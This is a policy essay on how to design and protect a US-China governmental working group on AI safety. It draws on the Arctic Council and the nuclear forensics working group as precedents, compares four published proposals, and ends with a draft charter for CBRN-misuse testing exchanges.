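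The legal problem has already affected US-China science. The two countries signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and usually renewed it for five years at a time. In August 2023 and again in February 2024 they extended it for only six months, and then it lapsed. In December 2024 they renewed it in a narrower form that covers basic research but excludes critical and emerging technologies. An AI working group would therefore probably need its own agreement. If that agreement renewed automatically, officials would not have to argue for it again every few years.

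Even very small expenses can create legal problems for a working group. In 2011 the US Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. Federal auditors later found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on a dialogue about innovation. A separate budget that Congress had approved in advance would protect the group's staff from that kind of finding, though a later Congress could still remove the money.

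Test messages address only some of the reasons a call goes unanswered. A fault that appears at a random time goes undiscovered for six months on average with yearly tests, but only about two weeks with monthly ones. But China
 declined the American call in 2023 on purpose. A duty officer who already has permission to reply would be more useful then than better equipment. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

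If governments stop meeting, a Track 2 group could continue part of the work. There are many candidates. The safety organisation Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel. But outside experts have no access to secret tests, cannot make commitments on a government's behalf and lack diplomatic protection. In December 2018, nine days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive, China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for a research organisation, and held him for almost three years.

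A simple calculation favours a charter with many modest protections over one with a single very strong protection. Suppose each of these six problems has a 5% chance of ending the group in any year, independently of the others. The group would then have a 21% chance of lasting five years. Removing one problem would raise this to 28%, while halving the risk from all six would raise it to 47%. The 5% is invented, and the problems are not independent, since a spying scandal can lead legislators to cut the group's funding.

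### Two groups after 2022

The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group brings together specialists who work out where smuggled uranium or plutonium came from. It began in the mid-1990s with the support of the G7 countries and Russia, after police in Europe had seized several batches of such material. It is not based on a treaty, and scientists and police officers attend as practitioners, not negotiators. In its main exercises, organisers send samples of the same nuclear material to laboratories in many countries, which report their findings after 24 hours, one week and two months. The published results identify the laboratories only by code names, so that a laboratory's mistake does not embarrass its country.

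This group continued its exercises and newsletter after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which it had advised on forensics, stopped meeting. The two bodies worked on much the same subject, but the forensics group did not need the United States and Russia to lead it together. It is unclear how much Russian laboratories have contributed since 2022, so the group may have survived largely because its other members could carry on without them, which would not be possible in a group of only two members.

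The method would transfer quite well to AI. Two governments could give the same open-weight models to several laboratories in each country and use code names for the laboratories. They would learn how much results vary within one country, which they need to know before they can interpret a difference between countries.

The Arctic Council gives better evidence of what happens when members walk out. The eight countries with Arctic territory, including Russia and the United States, founded it in 1996 and excluded military security from its work. Its six working groups study subjects such as pollution, wildlife and emergency response. Russia held the chair when it invaded Ukraine. On 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion began, the other seven governments stopped attending Council meetings, including working group meetings.

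The work resumed in stages. In June 2022 the seven governments restarted projects that did not involve Russia. Norway took over the chair in May 2023, and that August all eight governments agreed on a procedure for the working groups to make decisions in writing. In February 2024 they agreed to let the groups meet online again, with Russians taking part. Russia suspended its annual payments to the Council the same month. When Denmark took the chair in May 2025, the members were still meeting online.

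The Arctic Council deals with technical subjects and excludes military matters, but cooperation with Russia still broke off in 2022. A change of chair on a date fixed long before seems to have helped the Council recover, because the other seven governments could return without going to meetings that Russia led. The Council also had a permanent secretariat and could fall back on written decisions. Even so, the working groups took about two years to resume meetings with Russia. Ice and wildlife change slowly enough for scientists to make up some of that time, although Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline and its missing data left large gaps. In AI, several generations of models can appear in two years.

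### Published proposals

Specialists began proposing designs for a US-China group before the Geneva talks. Of the four compared here, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* dates from 2024 and the other three from 2026.

| Proposal | Scope | Members | First tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | AI safety and stability, mainly civilian | The two governments | Share standards and procedures for testing |
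| Singer | Extreme risks only | Officials, advised by AI developers | Discuss how to test models and organise red teams |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Hacking, weapons and dangerous unreliability | Senior officials and technical experts from key agencies | Exchange methods for testing and reducing risks |
| Kimmel | One or two subjects, with CBRN misuse as a leading candidate | Officials, advised by companies, scientists and others | Exchange information on incidents and risks |

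All four favour a narrow agenda, and three of them start with testing. They differ on how to treat grievances. CNAS expects China to complain about export controls and the United States about human rights, and would let both do so briefly before moving on. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models from the agenda altogether. CNAS's approach is probably more realistic for the first meeting, because no chairman can stop a delegation from reading out a prepared complaint, and limiting its time would do less damage than arguing about whether to allow it.

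The proposals also differ on whether the group should negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of ideas without trading concessions. They think Triolo, who hopes the governments can define red lines, expects too much of the next phase. Kimmel would start with exchanges of information that require little of either side, but wants them to grow into real technical and political cooperation. An exchange without bargaining has fewer ways to fail, because neither side can accuse the other of breaking a promise. But it also gives leaders little to show for their support, and a group is easy to abandon when nobody powerful values it. Kimmel's gradual approach handles that problem better.

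Singer is the most specific about secrecy. He would let the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, but not how they get models to disclose sensitive information or what specialist biological knowledge they put into models. He also wants American officials to consult AI companies so that the officials do not give away secrets by accident, while remembering that companies have their own interests. Kimmel would widen the consultation by asking for public comments on AI safety, as Washington did for its new trade board with China.

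These four proposals come from American publications. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has suggested similar first steps, including technical exchanges on testing and a dialogue on terms. She also suggests exercises in which the two sides work through imagined AI emergencies, together or separately, according to AI Safety in China. The 2026 proposals focus much more on what the group should discuss than on what should happen if one side withdraws.

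### A one-page charter

The following draft combines the proposals with the protections in the table of six problems. No government has put forward such a text.

1. Purpose. The group compares ways to assess and reduce the risk that non-state actors will use AI models to make or use CBRN weapons. It does not discuss chips, export controls, military AI or either government's own weapons.
2. Members. Each government names six people: two who test AI models, two CBRN specialists, one diplomat and one official who reports to the president's office. Each has a named deputy from the permanent staff, who attends at least one meeting a year.
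3. Meetings. The group meets in Singapore every March and by video every September, without invitations. If members cannot travel, they meet by video. If they cannot do that, they exchange papers on the same date.
4. First tasks. In the first year, members write a glossary and compare how each side would grade ten imaginary models. In the second year, each side tests the same open-weight models, and the two sides exchange yes-or-no results.
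5. Information. Members share only what is on a list that both governments have approved. The list leaves out test questions, prompts that defeated safeguards, weapons data and the weights of closed models. Both sides sign a log of everything they exchange.
6. Contact. Each side runs a duty desk. The desks exchange test messages on the first Monday of every month and reply within 24 hours. Duty officers need no permission to acknowledge a message.
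7. Money. Each government pays its own costs from a separate budget.
8. Outside disputes. A government may postpone one meeting a year by up to 60 days without giving a reason. The monthly messages continue.
9. Breaches. A government that suspects a leak or spying within the group may stop sharing information at once, but its members must meet the other side within 30 days.
10. Reserve group. One research institution from each country follows the unclassified work and continues it if the governments stop.
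11. Term. The charter runs for four years from June 2027 and renews itself. Either president may end it by signing a notice, which takes effect after six months.

A four-year term that starts in June 2027 will always come up for renewal in the third year of an American presidential term, well away from the change of presidents. Article 8 replaces a plain promise never to link the group to other disputes, because Beijing would be unlikely to sign a statement that Taiwan has nothing to do with its relations with Washington, and would probably ignore one in a crisis. The charter is a political arrangement because a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The charter would take effect sooner than a treaty but bind a later president less.

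The charter does not settle which officials the group answers to. If the group stays under the trade talks, it will have the attention of Bessent and He Lifeng, but it will also be close to the disputes most likely to cause trouble. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over new American chip restrictions in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The foreign ministries could offer a second route. Global Times' *Chinese Vice FM holds talks with US* reports that Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu met senior State Department, White House and Pentagon officials in Washington in July, and that his ministry said afterwards that China was ready to carry out the presidents' understandings on AI. Naming a diplomat to each delegation would keep that route open if the trade talks broke down.

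### Four shocks

Suppose Washington approves a large arms sale to Taiwan in February and Beijing announces retaliation a week later. Article 8 would let China show its anger by moving the March meeting to May without ending the work, which it might prefer if it valued the group. But Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi raised both AI safety and Taiwan with Trump in Shenzhen, so he may treat them as parts of a single relationship. If Beijing stayed away for about 15 months, as it did from military talks after August 2022, a group meeting every March and September would miss three meetings.

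The monthly messages have a better chance of continuing through a Taiwan crisis, because stopping messages the public never sees would send no public signal. The research institutions could keep testing open-weight models, though without either government's secret tests. The charter fails if Beijing wants its retaliation as visible and broad as possible, and it would almost certainly fail if the two countries began fighting. An incident channel would be most valuable then, but neither side would have much reason to believe what the other sent through it.

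If American police arrested a Chinese member of the group for spying, his deputy could take his place at the next meeting. Chinese members would not have to travel to the United States, because the group meets in Singapore. Investigators could use the log to see within days what the arrested member had received through official exchanges. The log would not show what he had learned in conversation or stolen elsewhere, and members of Congress might not wait for the investigators' findings, as few politicians waited for careful evidence in 1999.

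In November 2026 the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, Ng reports, but the presidents still met as planned. Reuters reports that Bessent said the allegations did not come up in their meeting. This is only slightly encouraging, because the case did not involve anyone working on the AI dialogue. An arrest within the group would frighten the remaining specialists, especially Americans with security clearances, who could lose their careers if investigators questioned their foreign contacts. The group might continue formally while the best people refused to join it. If the arrested member had used the group as cover for spying, the United States would have good reason to end it.

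The charter is best suited to handling a leaked test. Members never exchange test questions, so if American questions appeared online, they would probably have leaked from the American side. A leak of the yes-or-no results would be worse, since attackers could learn from them which models to download. To find the source of a leak, each side could give every reader of a document a slightly different version. Two possible wordings in each of five places would give 32 versions, enough for all 24 members and deputies. This would identify whose copy had leaked, but not whether that person leaked it or a hacker stole it.

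Under Article 9, the injured side could stop sharing at once and would still have to meet within a month, but no rule could undo the damage from the leak. A company whose model was on the leaked list might lose customers and press its government, in Beijing or Washington, to leave the group. The governments could reduce this risk by exchanging results only about models with well-known dangers, but they would learn less.

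A change of government would also test the charter. A new American president takes office in January 2029, about 19 months into the charter's first four-year term, so the charter would still be in force without renewal. Deputies from the permanent staff would know the work and their Chinese counterparts. But the new president could leave the American seats empty, and nothing in the charter could compel anyone to fill them. CAISI's recent history is a warning, because the White House pushed out the center's new head in April 2026, four days after he started.

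China's leadership will also change at the Communist Party's next congress, due in the autumn of 2027, only months after the charter would begin. He Lifeng will be 72 by then, past the usual retirement age for the Politburo. The group would therefore need a second senior supporter in Beijing from the start, and the charter cannot provide one.

### Does a durable group give up leverage?

A serious objection to making a group hard to suspend is that it limits a government's ability to punish the other side, and so protects whichever side behaves worse. In 2022, seven Arctic governments walked out of the Arctic Council because they refused to sit in meetings led by Russia just after it had invaded Ukraine. If their specialists had kept attending, many people would have seen it as indifference to the invasion.

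But a threat to suspend talks is only useful if the other side would lose more from the suspension. Suppose the group is worth 3 units a year to China and 1 to the United States. Washington could make Beijing lose 3 by giving up 1. If the group is worth 2 to each, suspending it hurts both equally. In either case, Beijing would be unlikely to change its policy on Taiwan, or Washington its policy on chips, to preserve a committee of 12 specialists. A group on CBRN misuse offers little leverage on large questions, so neither side gives up much by protecting it from suspension.

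The answer is different when the bad conduct concerns the group's own subject. A government that steals test questions or lies about its results should lose access to the exchange, as Article 9 allows. The case is harder if a government gives a terrorist group CBRN weapons or uses them itself. Its partners might still want a warning about other plots, but they would have little reason to believe its assessments. They would probably want to keep the duty desk and end the rest, which the charter's all-or-nothing notice does not allow. An amendment could fix this by letting either side leave the exchange but keep the monthly messages.

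Governments can also show disapproval without stopping the work, by sending lower-ranking people, cancelling dinners and taking no photographs. The naval talks of the 1980s suggest that this has limits, since Moscow accepted plainer hospitality for several years but stayed away in 1985. The Pentagon had publicly announced that year's cuts to hospitality, which probably made them harder to accept.

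Legislators who learn late about quiet meetings may assume that officials had something to hide. Automatic renewal makes this worse by removing the regular occasion for debate. An annual confidential report to the relevant committees of Congress would help, although it could leak. Either president could still give notice at any time to end the group, but he would have to sign the notice himself, and his specialists would then have six months to tell him what the country would lose.
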